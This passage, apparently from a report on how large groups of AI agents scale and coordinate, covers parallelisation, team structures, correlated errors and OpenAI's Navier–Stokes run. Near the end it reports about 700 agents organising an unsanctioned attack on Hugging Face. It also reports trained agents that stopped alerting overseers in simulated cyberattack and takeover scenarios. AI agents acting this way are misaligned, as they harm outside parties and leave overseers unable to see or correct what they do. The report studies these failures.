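But on the four tasks where the researchers tried a single large team, its score fell when it grew from 64 agents to 100. Ten teams of ten beat the team of 100 on all four tasks, by 8% to 30%. On two of the tasks, the team of 100 did worse than the best of 100 agents that never communicated.

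Wang and colleagues explain this with a simple statistical model. If the results of separate attempts follow a normal distribution, then

expected best result of *n* attempts = mean + *a*ₙ × standard deviation

where *a*ₙ is about 1.5 for ten attempts and 2.5 for 100. On one task, which involved classifying the points of a network, single agents scored 52.1 on average with a standard deviation of 11.8. The best of 100 should then score about 82. Teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5, so the best of ten teams should score about 92. The measured advantage was somewhat larger than this predicts. One team of 100 counts as a single attempt, so *a*ₙ is zero and it gets only its own average.

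The formula also shows why each additional separate attempt helps less. Going from ten attempts to 100 adds only about one standard deviation. In the experiments, the first 50 separate agents achieved 81% to 100% of the improvement that 100 achieved.

Giving one agent more time did not help much either. On the network task, doubling its time from 6 hours to 12 raised its average score from 52.0 to only 52.7. Two agents working together for 6 hours used the same number of agent-hours and raised the average by 5.4 points.

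Teams of small models can sometimes outperform a stronger model at the same cost. On the proof task, Wang and colleagues could run eight teams of the small model for the price of five GPT-5.6 Sol agents, and the teams scored 52.0 against the agents' 47.9. The teams won on four of the eight tasks compared at equal cost. Extra attempts by a larger model help less if they are all similar, because the best is then little better than the average.

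Other comparisons using equal computation have been less favourable to groups. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) tested a team and a single agent on 134 simulated household tasks. When both made the same number of calls to the model, the team completed two more tasks than the single agent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In another version, the team got two to three times as much computation, and both completed 73.9% of the tasks.

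*Evolving Agent Teams* (2026) compared a team of agents with a single agent at equal spending on two programming tasks. The first was to speed up a calculation on an AMD chip. After each had spent $300, the team had made it 2.13 times as fast and the single agent 1.65 times. The second was to speed up a program that had already been through one round of improvement. At $200, the two were nearly tied, with the team having gained 5.6% and the single agent 4.7%.

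The team spent its $200 in 8 hours, though, while the single agent took 20. After 20 hours, the team had spent $509 and gained 8.3%. The two were about equal per dollar in this case, but the team could put more money to use before the deadline, which is an advantage for an owner with plenty of chips and little time.

### Problems that single agents do not solve

In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (17 September 2026), Park, Kontonis and colleagues at Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley looked for abilities that only a group of agents has. Their work is separate from *Agensh*. They gave identical agents a shared folder for posting results, failures and evidence, and asked each to try a different approach. An agent was supposed to adopt another's approach only after seeing a clearly better result.

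The main test was the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, in which players must work out the rules themselves. The agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is weak at these games. The table shows the average share of games the agents solved completely.

| Agents | Working separately | Communicating | Separate agents needed to match the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4% | 4.6% | 13 |
| 5 | 2.2% | 8.0% | 33 |

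In the game LP85, none of 64 single agents finished all the levels, but teams of five did in 13 of 20 trials. This is strong evidence that communication helped, though it doesn't prove that a single agent could never finish the game.

If single agents had a 4.6% chance of success, 64 of them would still all fail about one time in twenty. With that chance, at least one of five separate agents would succeed about 21% of the time, far less often than the team did. Roughly matching the team would take 23 separate agents, or about 105 if each had a 1% chance. In this experiment, then, five agents working as a team could do what might otherwise take dozens or hundreds, or might not happen at all.

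The teams also used tokens more efficiently, once they had enough of them. By the end, a team had used nearly twice as many tokens as the same number of separate agents, but matching its success rate by adding separate agents would have taken about four to five times as many tokens as the team used. When each agent had written fewer than about 400,000 tokens, the separate agents did better. Communicating takes effort at the start, and it is worthwhile only if the agents have time to build on what the others found.

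A team of five agents raised a weak model's success rate on the benchmark to 8%. Most of the gain came from four games, and the model still failed at most of the others, whether it worked alone or as a team. Park and colleagues note that newer models such as GPT-6 Astra now do well on the benchmark. Using a better model therefore improved results more than adding copies of the weak one.

In a second test, four GPT-5.6 Sol agents had 96 hours to write the smallest program they could for recognising handwritten digits with at least 99.4% accuracy. The team's program was 1,957 bytes, compared with 2,461 for the best earlier human solution and 3,160 for the best single agents. A program's size and accuracy are easy to measure, so the agents could tell which of each other's ideas to build on. On Terminal-Bench, where such feedback is less reliable, two communicating agents did no better than two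 working separately.

These studies disagree about which tasks groups help with most. Park and colleagues found the largest benefit on the hardest levels, and Wang and colleagues found little benefit on tasks that were already easy for the model. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* reported the largest benefit on easy tasks. The results may differ because a group helps when a task is too hard for one agent to finish but easy enough for some agent to make visible progress. Which tasks fall in that range depends on the model.

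None of these experiments needed the agents to run at the same time. A harness could have run Park and colleagues' five agents in turns on one machine and passed messages between them. The team would have solved the same games, but later. It did better than one agent because it had several separate lines of thought that could exchange results, and because it did more work.

### The parallelisation exponent

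Economists who study research have a compact way to describe how much a group loses when its members work side by side. If *N* is the number of workers, they assume that

pace of work ∝ *N*^λ

The *parallelisation exponent*, λ, is 1 if twice as many workers always go twice as fast, and 0 if extra workers make no difference. Economists also call it the "stepping on toes" parameter. A job that takes one agent time *T* takes *N* agents *T* ÷ *N*^λ. Since all *N* agents work for that long, the total labour is *N*^(1−λ) times what one agent would need.

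The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for groups of GPT-5.6 Sol agents, according to Understanding AI. He considers this very similar to what economists have found for human teams. The table shows what these values would mean for 10,000 agents.

| λ | Gain in pace from doubling the group | Pace of 10,000 agents compared with one | Total labour compared with one |
|---|---|---|---|
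| 0.5 | 41% | 100 times | 100 times |
| 0.6 | 52% | about 250 times | about 40 times |
| 0.7 | 62% | about 630 times | about 16 times |
| 1 | 100% | 10,000 times | the same |

With λ = 0.6, 10,000 agents would take about a day to finish a job that takes one agent 250 days. The owner would get the result 249 days sooner, but the agents would do 10,000 days of work in total instead of 250. That much extra work isn't worthwhile for routine bookkeeping, though it could well be for a vaccine.

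Epoch's increasing returns to computing power hold only if each doubling of the copies brings a gain of more than 41% (λ = 0.5), the bottom of Ord's range. On Epoch's central estimate of the value of extra training, doubling the computing power would multiply output by about 2.3 at λ = 0.6 and by exactly 2 at λ = 0.5.

People in organisations also get in one another's way. If 30,000 copies and 30,000 experts have the same skill, speed and λ, they make progress at the same pace, whatever λ is. Inefficient teamwork is therefore an objection to the copies only if they work together less efficiently than people do.

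When λ is below 1, making up for speed with numbers takes many more copies. The earlier figure of 300,000 copies, to match in one year what Genewein and colleagues' 30,000 experts do in ten, assumes λ = 1. With λ = 0.6, going ten times as fast takes about 46 times as many copies, or 1.4 million. Ord's range for λ gives between 800,000 and 3 million. These figures are all below Epoch's central estimate of 7 million digital workers for OpenAI alone, but well above its low estimate of 400,000. If each copy thought ten times as fast as an expert, 30,000 would be enough.

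To estimate λ from an experiment, a researcher compares how long groups of different sizes take to reach the same result. If ten agents are four times as fast as one, λ is log 4 ÷ log 10, or about 0.6. The estimate can depend heavily on how the researcher counts the agents. In Agensh, 128 agents reached 30% on pandoc in about a third of the time that 8 agents took. Sixteen times as many agents were therefore about three times as fast, which gives λ ≈ 0.4. But because of the staggered start, only 60 of the 128 agents were running by then, and the average over the whole period was about 30. Using that average gives λ ≈ 0.8. Neither estimate is precise, because the researchers checked the score only every half hour.

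Using a single value of λ also assumes that the thousandth doubling helps as much as the first. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* criticises standard growth models for this assumption. Progress speeds up only as far as people can divide research into different useful tasks, carry them out at the same time, and combine the results. The experiments with Claude Opus 5.5 suggest that λ falls as a group grows, since most of the benefit came from the first ten agents. But λ may rise with training, according to Understanding AI, because developers have only recently begun to train models to work in groups.

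Nobody has measured λ for the largest groups of agents. When OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, it said that around 10,000 agents had worked on it for 88 hours. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who works on multi-agent systems, said that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well, but that the company had not run the comparison because of the expense. If λ were 0.6, 1,000 agents would have taken about 15 days and used 60% less total labour. Brown attributed most of the success to the model and less than a tenth to the multi-agent approach.

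### Are the returns on harder problems logarithmic?

In October 2026, the futurist Ramez Naam argued that even millions or billions of copies of today's models would be unlikely to make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems. He accepts that more agents can solve many problems faster, but says they do much less to make harder problems solvable.

Naam ranks the possible returns from adding agents. In the best case, doubling the number of agents more than doubles output, and in the next best, it exactly doubles output. Power laws rank lower, with output growing as *N*^λ, where *N* is the number of agents and λ is less than 1. Doubling output then takes 4 times as many agents if λ is 0.5, 32 times as many if it is 0.2, and 1,024 times as many if it is 0.1.

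Logarithmic returns are worse still. Each tenfold increase in agents adds the same amount, so going from one agent to ten improves results as much as going from 100 million to a billion. In Naam's last category, each tenfold increase adds less than the one before, and the gains may stop altogether. He thinks the clearest evidence on larger teams shows logarithmic returns or weaker ones, far below those assumed in some growth models of AI research.

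At the latest rate of 1.4 points per doubling of agents, a group would need about 300 million agents to pass 80% of the pandoc tests in six hours. If the gain per doubling kept falling, the group might not reach 80% in that time however many agents it had. Returns this weak would largely defeat premise 5 for a single hard project, though not for separate jobs.

There is some evidence for Naam's view, but not much, as he acknowledges. The two largest studies of group size, Agensh and the tests of Claude Opus 5.5, each cover one model, and Agensh used more than 128 agents on only one task. Wang and colleagues found that a single large team did worse with 100 agents than with 64, though both sizes are below the bottom of Naam's ranking. The same 100 agents did much better in groups of ten, so the decline was at least partly due to how they were organized. The teams also used a small model, which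 may cope less well with a busy forum than a leading model would.

In Park and colleagues' games, by contrast, the benefit of communicating grew faster than the team. A team of three did as well as 13 separate agents, or 4.3 per member, while a team of five did as well as 33, or 6.6 per member. However, two small team sizes can't establish a trend, and Park and colleagues expect that returns may diminish beyond five agents.

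Test scores can also misrepresent the returns from adding agents. A score can't rise above 100%, so it has to flatten eventually. And equal increases in score may take unequal amounts of work. Suppose each test in a benchmark takes twice as much work to pass as the one before. A group that does twice as much work then passes only one more test. Its score would rise only logarithmically with the number of agents, even if they never got in one another's way (λ = 1).

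As agents are added, a group's score could grow much more slowly than its pace. In Agensh, the average score rose roughly as *N*^0.08 between 1 and 128 agents. On that trend, doubling the score would take about 4,600 times as many agents, while doubling the pace with λ = 0.6 would take only about three times as many.

This doesn't refute Naam, because his claim is about harder problems, including ones that each take twice as much work as the last. But it does change what his claim implies. If the difficulty lies in the problems, it also slows human organisations and a single agent that works for longer. A company that doubled its staff of programmers would face the same tests. The comparison with humanity then depends on how much more work the copies could do than people, and so on their number, speed and cost. If the difficulty lies in how agents work together, it counts against the copies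 in particular. We mostly can't tell which is true from current experiments, because they don't include a human team of the same size for comparison.

An owner can also use the agents' speed to get further results when one discovery depends on another. With λ = 0.6, 10,000 agents would do in about two weeks what takes one agent ten years. They could then use that solution to start on the next problem, while the single agent was still at the beginning of the first. Understanding AI gives the example of agents that run experiments on how to improve AI. The agents would not get smarter during the project, but the next model could be smarter. How much time they save would depend on how long the experiments take and whether the agents keep making progress. On Wang and colleagues' network task, a single agent had almost stopped improving after six hours.

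## How do groups of agents coordinate, and how does coordination fail?

How a group is organised can matter as much as its size. Wang and colleagues' 100 agents, for example, did better as ten teams of ten than as a single team. Agents in a group have to divide the work, pass on what the others need to know and combine their results, and each step can go wrong.

### Four ways to organise the same job

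Suppose ten agents have to do a year's accounts for a chain of 50 bakeries. Partway through, one notices that the chain's flour supplier began leaving sales tax off its invoices in June. The others need to know this, or they will get their own shops' accounts wrong.

The chain could appoint a lead agent, which gives each of the others five or six shops and collects the results. The agent that spots the change reports it to the lead, which has to recognise that it matters and tell the other agents.

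The agents could instead message one another freely and decide among themselves who handles which shops. Agents that are in touch then share news quickly. But two agents may handle the same shop, and an agent that nobody messages won't find out about the invoices.

With a shared board, each agent posts which shops it is claiming and what it finds, for all the others to see. The note about the flour supplier stays up for any agent that looks later. But if the note gives the wrong month, all the agents may copy the mistake.

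The fourth arrangement is a market, in which an agent with work to hand out announces it, others bid, and the best bid wins. An early example is the Contract Net protocol of 1980, which *Superminds Test* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes in a survey of multi-agent systems. Copies of one model have the same skills, so their bids can differ only because of what each has read, which tools it has and how busy it is. An agent that has already gone through the flour invoices could make the best bid to correct them for all 50 shops. But someone first has to realise that this job needs doing and announce it.

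Developers often combine these arrangements. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind gave 100 agents 71 mathematics problems, a public bulletin board, private messaging and a shared library of successful submissions.

Liu (2026), in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, compared several arrangements with a single agent. The headline figures are simulated. A computer generated 8,000 artificial tasks and calculated how each arrangement would do:

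| Arrangement | Change in chance of success, compared with one agent |
|---|---|
| Committee that debates | −24 points |
| Lead agent | −12 points |
| Market | +6 points |
| Shared board | +19 points |
| Arrangement chosen to suit each task | +23 points |

No AI agent attempted any of these tasks, so the results depend on Liu's assumptions about how much is lost when one agent hands work to another.

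Liu also ran real models, but only 12 times per arrangement with commercial models and 8 times with small open ones. These runs did not include a lead agent, a committee or a market. A single commercial agent succeeded every time, so a group had little room to improve on it. The shared board produced slightly better work, but the single agent was the most efficient once Liu counted the overhead of coordination. Among the open models, the single agent succeeded in four of eight runs and each group arrangement in five, which is far too little evidence to say which arrangement is best.

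### How much communication a group needs

In a group of *n* agents, each can talk to *n* − 1 others. Multiplying these numbers counts every pair twice, so

possible pairs = *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2

Ten agents form 45 pairs, and 10,000 agents form about 50 million. If everyone communicates only through a lead, a group of *n* agents has *n* − 1 connections, or 9,999 for the larger group.

Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, estimate what this costs in working time. If each connection takes up a fraction *c* of an agent's time, the average share of time that agents spend on coordination is

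- *c*(*n* − 1) when everyone talks to everyone
- 2*c*(*n* − 1) ÷ *n* when agents communicate only up and down a reporting tree.

Suppose *c* is 1%. If ten agents all talk to one another, each spends 9% of its time communicating. With 101 agents, communication takes up all their time. In a reporting tree, agents spend less than 2% of their time communicating on average, however large the group becomes.

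However, the average doesn't show the burden on the lead. If 100 agents all report to one lead, the lead spends all its time dealing with them. Large groups therefore need layers of management. If each manager can handle ten reports, 10,000 workers need 1,111 managers in four layers. If each can handle 100, the same workers need only 101, in two layers.

Copies of an AI system might need fewer layers of management than people do. A lead agent can read reports much faster than a human manager and can check the full record of what another agent did. The owner can also start every worker from a copy of the lead's working memory, so the lead doesn't have to brief them. Copies don't compete for pay or promotion, so lead agents may spend less time dealing with rivalries. This argument is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it.

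Fewer layers would also mean fewer summaries. Suppose each manager's summary keeps 90% of the details that matter. A detail such as the change in the flour invoices then has a 66% chance of getting through four layers and an 81% chance of getting through two.

The size of a lead agent's working memory limits how much it can take in from its workers. Avalon-M1's agents can hold about 131,000 tokens. When an agent reaches about 115,000, its harness keeps up to 33,000 of the most recent tokens and replaces the rest, about 82,000 or more, with a summary of at most 12,000. A hundred reports of 1,000 tokens each would almost fill a lead's memory. The lead could ask for shorter reports, but then the workers would have to decide what to leave out.

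Agents have sometimes formed layers of management without being told to. Zarov and colleagues cite a test from the Claude Opus 5.5 system card, in which a team of 100 agents had only messaging tools. When the agents wrote proofs in Lean, about a dozen became sub-leads between the lead and the rest. If the sub-leads shared the other agents equally, each had about seven helpers, which would not be unusual for a human manager. The team stayed flat when it built a knowledge base, so the need for layers depended on the task, at least in this test.

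### Training agents to work together

Understanding AI reports that, according to OpenAI's Noam Brown, earlier reasoning models worked poorly with other agents. He said developers had trained them to think alone, so messages from other agents distracted them. OpenAI now trains some of its models in environments with other agents, gives them messaging tools, and encourages them to pursue shared objectives. Brown called this very difficult. He attributed the eventual success mainly to more general and powerful models, and did not say what else had changed.

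General Reasoning, the company that developed Avalon-M1, has described its method in much more detail. It trained a model that has 120 billion weights and uses 12 billion of them for each token. One agent acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight specialists. All the agents have the same weights and differ only in their role, their instructions, their tools and what they have read. They share files and a message board, and can send private messages.

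Each organisation received one score at the end of a run. Training then made everything its agents wrote more or less likely depending on that score, without assigning credit to individual agents. A shared score gave agents no reason to hurry, so each run also had a deadline, which rose from two hours early in training to just over five at the end. Organisations also lost points if they hired fewer specialists than they were allowed.

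After training, Zarov and colleagues compared an organisation of up to eight specialists with a single agent. They also tested a single agent that had to write as many tokens as the organisation, and eight separate agents with another copy choosing among their answers.

| Test | One agent | Organisation | One agent, as many tokens | Eight separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO-ProofBench (advanced proofs) | 23.8% | 39.0% | 38.8% | 34.8% |
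| JobBench (professional work) | 21.4% | 37.0% | 33.0% | 25.2% |
| BrowseComp-Internal (search) | 19.3% | 28.0% | 20.7% | 35.8% |
| Terminal-Bench (programming) | 48.3% | 41.6% | 42.7% | 49.4% |

The organisation did better than the ordinary single agent on 12 of 16 tests, and its average score over all 16 was 3.6 points higher. Most of the benefit came from writing more tokens. On the tests where the organisation did better, a single agent that wrote as many tokens achieved about four fifths of the improvement. That agent took about three times as long, so coordination mainly saved time.

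Two other models did worse as organisations than alone on 12 of the 16 tests, although one of them came from the same base model as Avalon-M1. This suggests that models have to learn to work in groups, but Zarov and colleagues point out that the other models may have had trouble with an unfamiliar harness. They also did not train a single agent with the same computing power for comparison, so it is unclear how much group training helped.

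During training, the share of organisations that included a review of another agent's work rose from 40% to 67%. Lead engineers rose from about 1% of hires on software projects to 11%, and the specialists read a lead's record 15 times as often as another colleague's. However, the leads were more like senior programmers than managers. They mostly wrote the central part of the program while others tested and extended it, and they used only 6.5% of their tool calls for coordination, compared with 31% for the other specialists.

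Coordination took 12% of working time in organisations with one specialist and 30% in those with eight. This growth fits the formula for a reporting tree much better than the formula for a group in which every agent talks to every other. But the largest organisation had only nine agents, so the same pattern may not hold for thousands.

Training on a shared score did not always make the agents cooperate better. In one experiment, eight agents each chose between a small guaranteed reward and a larger one that they would get only if at least six of them chose it. The share choosing the larger reward fell from 98% early in training to 56% at the end. The agents increasingly reasoned that they could not rely on the others, even though they all had the same weights.

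Coordination may also help strong agents less than weak ones. Avalon-M1 does not test this, but Zarov and colleagues cite *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), which compared a single agent with four kinds of group and found that coordinating did more harm than good when the single agent already did well. If this holds for larger jobs too, premise 5 will become harder to satisfy as models improve. But when a single agent already does well on a test, a group has little room to do better, and the same agent might gain more from working with others on a job it can't finish alone.

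### Agents that ignore one another

A large population of agents can have very little coordination. Li and colleagues tested this on MoltBook, a social media site for AI agents with more than two million members. They added their own agents, disguised as ordinary members, and had them post problems for others to solve.

A test of MoltBook's agents began with 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. More than 98% received no comments, and only 0.19% received a comment with the right answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the models MoltBook's agents commonly use, got 15.7% right alone. On the 35 questions that did receive comments, the discussion as a whole reached the right answer 8.6% of the time, compared with 20% for Claude alone.

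Agents did little better on easier problems. In 103 cases, the researchers posted a school mathematics problem and put the facts needed to solve it in separate comments. Ninety-three of these posts received no outside reply. The replies to the other 10 included 12 attempts at a solution, of which 11 were correct, so the agents could combine the facts when they tried. In another test, an agent only had to read the last number in a thread and continue counting. Thirty-five of the 50 posts received no reply, and only 6 of the 17 replies to the others continued the count correctly.

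These results show that putting millions of agents in one place doesn't make them work together. They are much weaker evidence about a company that runs a million copies for one purpose. MoltBook's agents had no shared task and no reason to answer a stranger's question, whereas a company can assign its copies a problem and reward them for solving it.

### Copies that make the same mistakes

When agents do communicate, their agreement may be weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose the bakery chain asks 1,000 copies to estimate next year's flour costs and takes the average. Averaging would cancel out most of the copies' errors if those errors were unrelated, but the copies have the same weights and may have read the same news, so they can all be too optimistic for the same reason.

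Statisticians describe this with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if the agents' errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. If each estimate has error variance σ² and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance of the average is

σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) ÷ *n*

With *m* fully independent estimates, it would be σ² ÷ *m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent opinions that the group is really worth:

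effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

| Copies | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 10 | 2.0 |

If the correlation between copies' errors (ρ) is 0.1, a thousand copies count as about 10 independent opinions, and another 999,000 copies add almost nothing. The effective number of independent opinions can't exceed 1 ÷ ρ, however large the group is, because the error that all the copies share never cancels out.

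This limit applies when an owner combines many judgements of the same question, not when the copies divide up work. A thousand copies can do the accounts of a thousand shops, although a shared misunderstanding of the tax rules would affect all of them. A good verifier also helps, because only one copy then needs to be right.

People make correlated mistakes too, since colleagues often share the same training and sources. The comparison with humanity depends on whether copies' errors are more closely correlated than those of human experts. That seems likely for copies of one model that read the same material, but we can't calculate the size of the difference from the formula.

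### Groups that split into camps

Pavlova and Tanaka (2026), in *Flag Game*, studied how agents combine different pieces of evidence. The researchers, from Harvard University and the Japanese company NTT's research laboratory, hid one of 28 national flags and showed each agent a randomly chosen piece covering a sixteenth of it. The agents then talked in pairs. One agent in each pair named a country and gave a one-sentence reason, and the other added this to its memory, which held the last eight messages.

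Among groups of GPT-4o agents, those with 16 agents had the highest average share of correct final answers. The table shows how the games ended. The ranges reflect stricter and looser definitions of agreement. The remaining games ended with scattered answers.

| Agents | Agreed on the right flag | Agreed on a wrong flag | Split into camps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50–53% | 26–34% | 13–24% |
| 16 | 50–53% | 0–11% | 18–45% |
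| 128 | 38–41% | 0% | 57–60% |

The explanation depends on the chance that at least one agent sees a piece of the flag that clearly suggests a country. Suppose 10% of pieces clearly identify the right country, 3% clearly suggest a particular wrong one, and the rest are ambiguous. If *a* is the share of pieces of a given kind and *N* is the number of agents, the chance that no agent sees a piece of that kind is (1 − *a*)^*N*.

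In a group of four, there is a 34% chance that at least one agent sees a piece that identifies the right flag. If nobody does, the group may agree on a wrong answer by chance. With 16 agents, the chance that at least one sees such a piece rises to 81%, while the chance that anyone sees a misleading piece is only 39%. With 128 agents, almost every group has some agents that saw an identifying piece and others that saw a misleading one. The agents with strong evidence stick to their answers and keep repeating them, while undecided agents copy whichever side they have talked to. In one game, 16 agents correctly agreed on France, but 64 split between France and Peru.

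A larger group therefore has more evidence but may use it less well. The decline beyond 16 agents is uncertain, since Pavlova and Tanaka played only about 40 games at each size, and only about five fewer ended in agreement on the right flag with 128 agents than with 16. The change from agreement on a wrong flag to disagreement is much clearer, and it may be an improvement, because someone checking the group's work can see a dispute but has no such warning when the group agrees on a wrong answer.

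GPT-4o is also an old model, and the researchers warn against drawing conclusions about groups of agents in real use. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions spread, reports that larger groups of language-model agents have more trouble reaching consensus unless the models are good at language. Groups of newer models might therefore split less often.

### What can reduce these failures

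One remedy is to mix different models. In a version of the flag game where all eight agents could see one another's answers, teams that combined GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 did better than teams of just one model. The two models were about equally accurate alone but made different mistakes. When GPT-4o was wrong, it usually named a country whose flag fit the piece it had seen, while GPT-5.4 more often named one whose flag didn't.

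Under the effective-number formula, making a group more varied can help more than adding copies. When the correlation between agents' errors, ρ, is 0.1, a group can't be worth more than 10 independent opinions, however many copies it has. Reducing ρ to 0.05 raises that limit to 20. But different models may have learned from much of the same text, so their errors are probably still somewhat correlated.

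An owner can also give agents independent evidence. Liu argues that two agents with different models and sources may be more diverse than five that share a model, instructions and search results. In the bakery example, one agent could estimate flour costs from past invoices and another from wheat prices. But evidence still has to spread through the group. When Pavlova and Tanaka gave an eighth of the agents a piece that clearly identified the flag, accuracy rose by about 40 percentage points in groups of eight but only 17 in groups of 128.

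The agents' instructions also matter. When all agents could see every answer, telling them to take the others' answers seriously raised accuracy from 54% to 81%. When they talked only in pairs, giving others' views moderately high weight worked best, and giving them more weight than that did harm. An agent that hears from only a few others can easily be misled if it trusts them too much.

Finally, agents can check one another's work before passing it on. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, errors multiplied 17.2-fold in groups of independent agents, because nothing caught them before the final result. But a reviewer with the same weights may miss a mistake for the same reason the first agent made it. A software test or proof checker avoids this problem, and a reviewer that uses a different model reduces it.

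### Coordination that nobody asked for

METR reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had organised themselves and joined an unsanctioned attack that July on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This shows that hundreds of agents can form teams and divide up work without anyone assigning their roles. It supports premise 5, which requires that large groups can coordinate, but it is also evidence that they may do so for purposes their owner never approved.

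The coordination was unprompted, but Understanding AI points out that OpenAI had been training its models to work with other agents. MoltBook's agents also had no assigned roles, and they mostly ignored one another. This contrast suggests that training and a common task matter much more than the number of agents, although the two cases differ in too many ways to separate their effects.

The incident also shows how a mistake can spread through a group that coordinates well. According to Pavlova and Tanaka, a few agents formed a false belief from limited evidence, and the belief spread to others and helped motivate the attack. Some agents expressed ethical doubts but rarely acted on them.

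A group of agents can become better at working together while telling people less about what it is doing. Zarov and colleagues tested this in simulations where agents could do something harmful. Avalon-M1's agents almost always refused, early and late in training. In a simulated cyberattack, though, an agent alerted the people in charge in 77% of runs early in training and in none at the end. In a scenario about taking control from people, agents raised concerns in every early run but in no more than 7% of later ones. Reports of an unsafe product fell and then largely recovered. The researchers suggest that agents stopped reporting because training never rewarded them for contacting anyone outside the group, but their experiments do not establish the cause.

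## What have the largest groups of agents done?

The largest group in the controlled experiments had 1,024 agents. In September 2026, OpenAI used about ten times as many on one mathematics problem and announced that the agents had solved it. Larger populations of agents exist, such as the two million on MoltBook, but they don't share a task.

### What the Navier–Stokes problem asks

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. Engineers use them to design aircraft, and forecasters use them to predict the weather. For a fluid with a constant density of 1, they are

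∂**u**/∂*t* + (**u** · ∇)**u** = −∇*p* + *ν*Δ**u** + **f**

∇ · **u** = 0

Here **u** is the fluid's velocity at each point, *p* is its pressure, *ν* is its viscosity (internal friction), and **f** is any outside force, such as the push of a propeller. The first equation is Newton's second law. The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid, and the right side adds up the forces on it. The second equation means the fluid can't be compressed.

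For about 90 years, mathematicians have wanted to know whether fluid motion that starts smoothly can develop a *singularity*, where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for a solution.

The institute accepts a proof of any one of four statements. Under statements A and B, the motion always stays smooth if no outside force acts on the fluid. Under statements C and D, the motion can break down, and the example may be *forced*, meaning that an outside force acts on the fluid. That force must be smooth, with no jumps or spikes. OpenAI's system proved C and D.

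Allowing a force may seem to make the problem easy. A mathematician can choose a motion whose speed becomes infinite and then work out what force would produce it:

**f** = ∂**u**/∂*t* + (**u** · ∇)**u** + ∇*p* − *ν*Δ**u**

But that force will usually become infinite too, which the rules forbid. The terms on the right have to grow without limit and still cancel so precisely that the remainder stays smooth. OpenAI's solution is a vortex that spirals inward as it stretches longer and thinner. Its centre spins faster and faster as it shrinks, while the total energy stays finite.

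The fluid in this solution starts at rest and moves only because a force pushes it, so the proof doesn't settle whether an unforced fluid can also break down.

### How OpenAI ran the agents

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the project began. On 1 September, four days after the company started training a new model, its researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems. They decided to try the model on all the problems still open. "We didn't expect it to solve any," Noam Brown said, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

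The researchers divided the agents into groups whose members could message one another. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Some worked on easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents worked on this problem for about 50 hours and proved that an unforced fluid without viscosity can develop a singularity.

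People made several decisions that shaped the work on Navier–Stokes:

- They gave statements A and B to some groups and C and D to others, so the agents looked for a proof in both directions.
- After the Euler result, they judged Navier–Stokes the most promising problem. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution.
- They encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on.
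- They switched the agents to a further trained version of the model when it became available.

The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once and had received ideas from other groups. It finished on 5 September, about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it.

The agents worked out the mathematics, but people decided where to put the effort. That decision mattered a good deal, because the agents wrote about 300 billion tokens across all the problems, fewer than half of them for Navier–Stokes.

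### How much work it took, and what it cost

Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours would do 880,000 hours of work, or about 100 years without a break. The true total is probably lower because many agents joined after the start.

The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes. If 10,000 agents shared this evenly over 88 hours, each wrote 13 million tokens, or about 41 a second. They also sent 2.7 million messages, or about one per agent every 20 minutes. Ten thousand agents form about 50 million pairs, so unless many messages went to several agents at once, most pairs never exchanged a message.

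OpenAI hasn't published an exact cost. Its executives told reporters that solving the problem cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*. Sébastien Bubeck, who led the project, estimated the computing cost at several million dollars in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. On his blog, the programmer Simon Willison put the cost of all 300 billion tokens at $15 million, based on the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the Navier–Stokes tokens alone would cost $6.5 million.

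OpenAI may have paid less than this, because public prices normally include a profit. It may also have paid more, if the new model takes more computing power to run. The calculation leaves out the cost of the text the agents read. Brown called the run a "very expensive process" in The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, but added that such costs tend to fall.

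The amount of human work that 130 billion tokens represent is harder to estimate. In *Noam Brown*, an interview with the researcher, Patel (2026) put it at 4,000 years of one person thinking full-time, which implies a thinking speed of about 200 words a minute. The conversions in Epoch's estimate of OpenAI's digital workers give lower figures. The table assumes 250 working days a year and a total cost of $6.5 million.

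| Basis for the conversion | Years of human work | Cost per year of work |
|---|---|---|
| Patel | 4,000 | $1,600 |
| Epoch, speed of human thought | about 2,200 | $3,000 |
| Epoch, GPT-5's token use on software tasks | 65–650 | $10,000–$100,000 |

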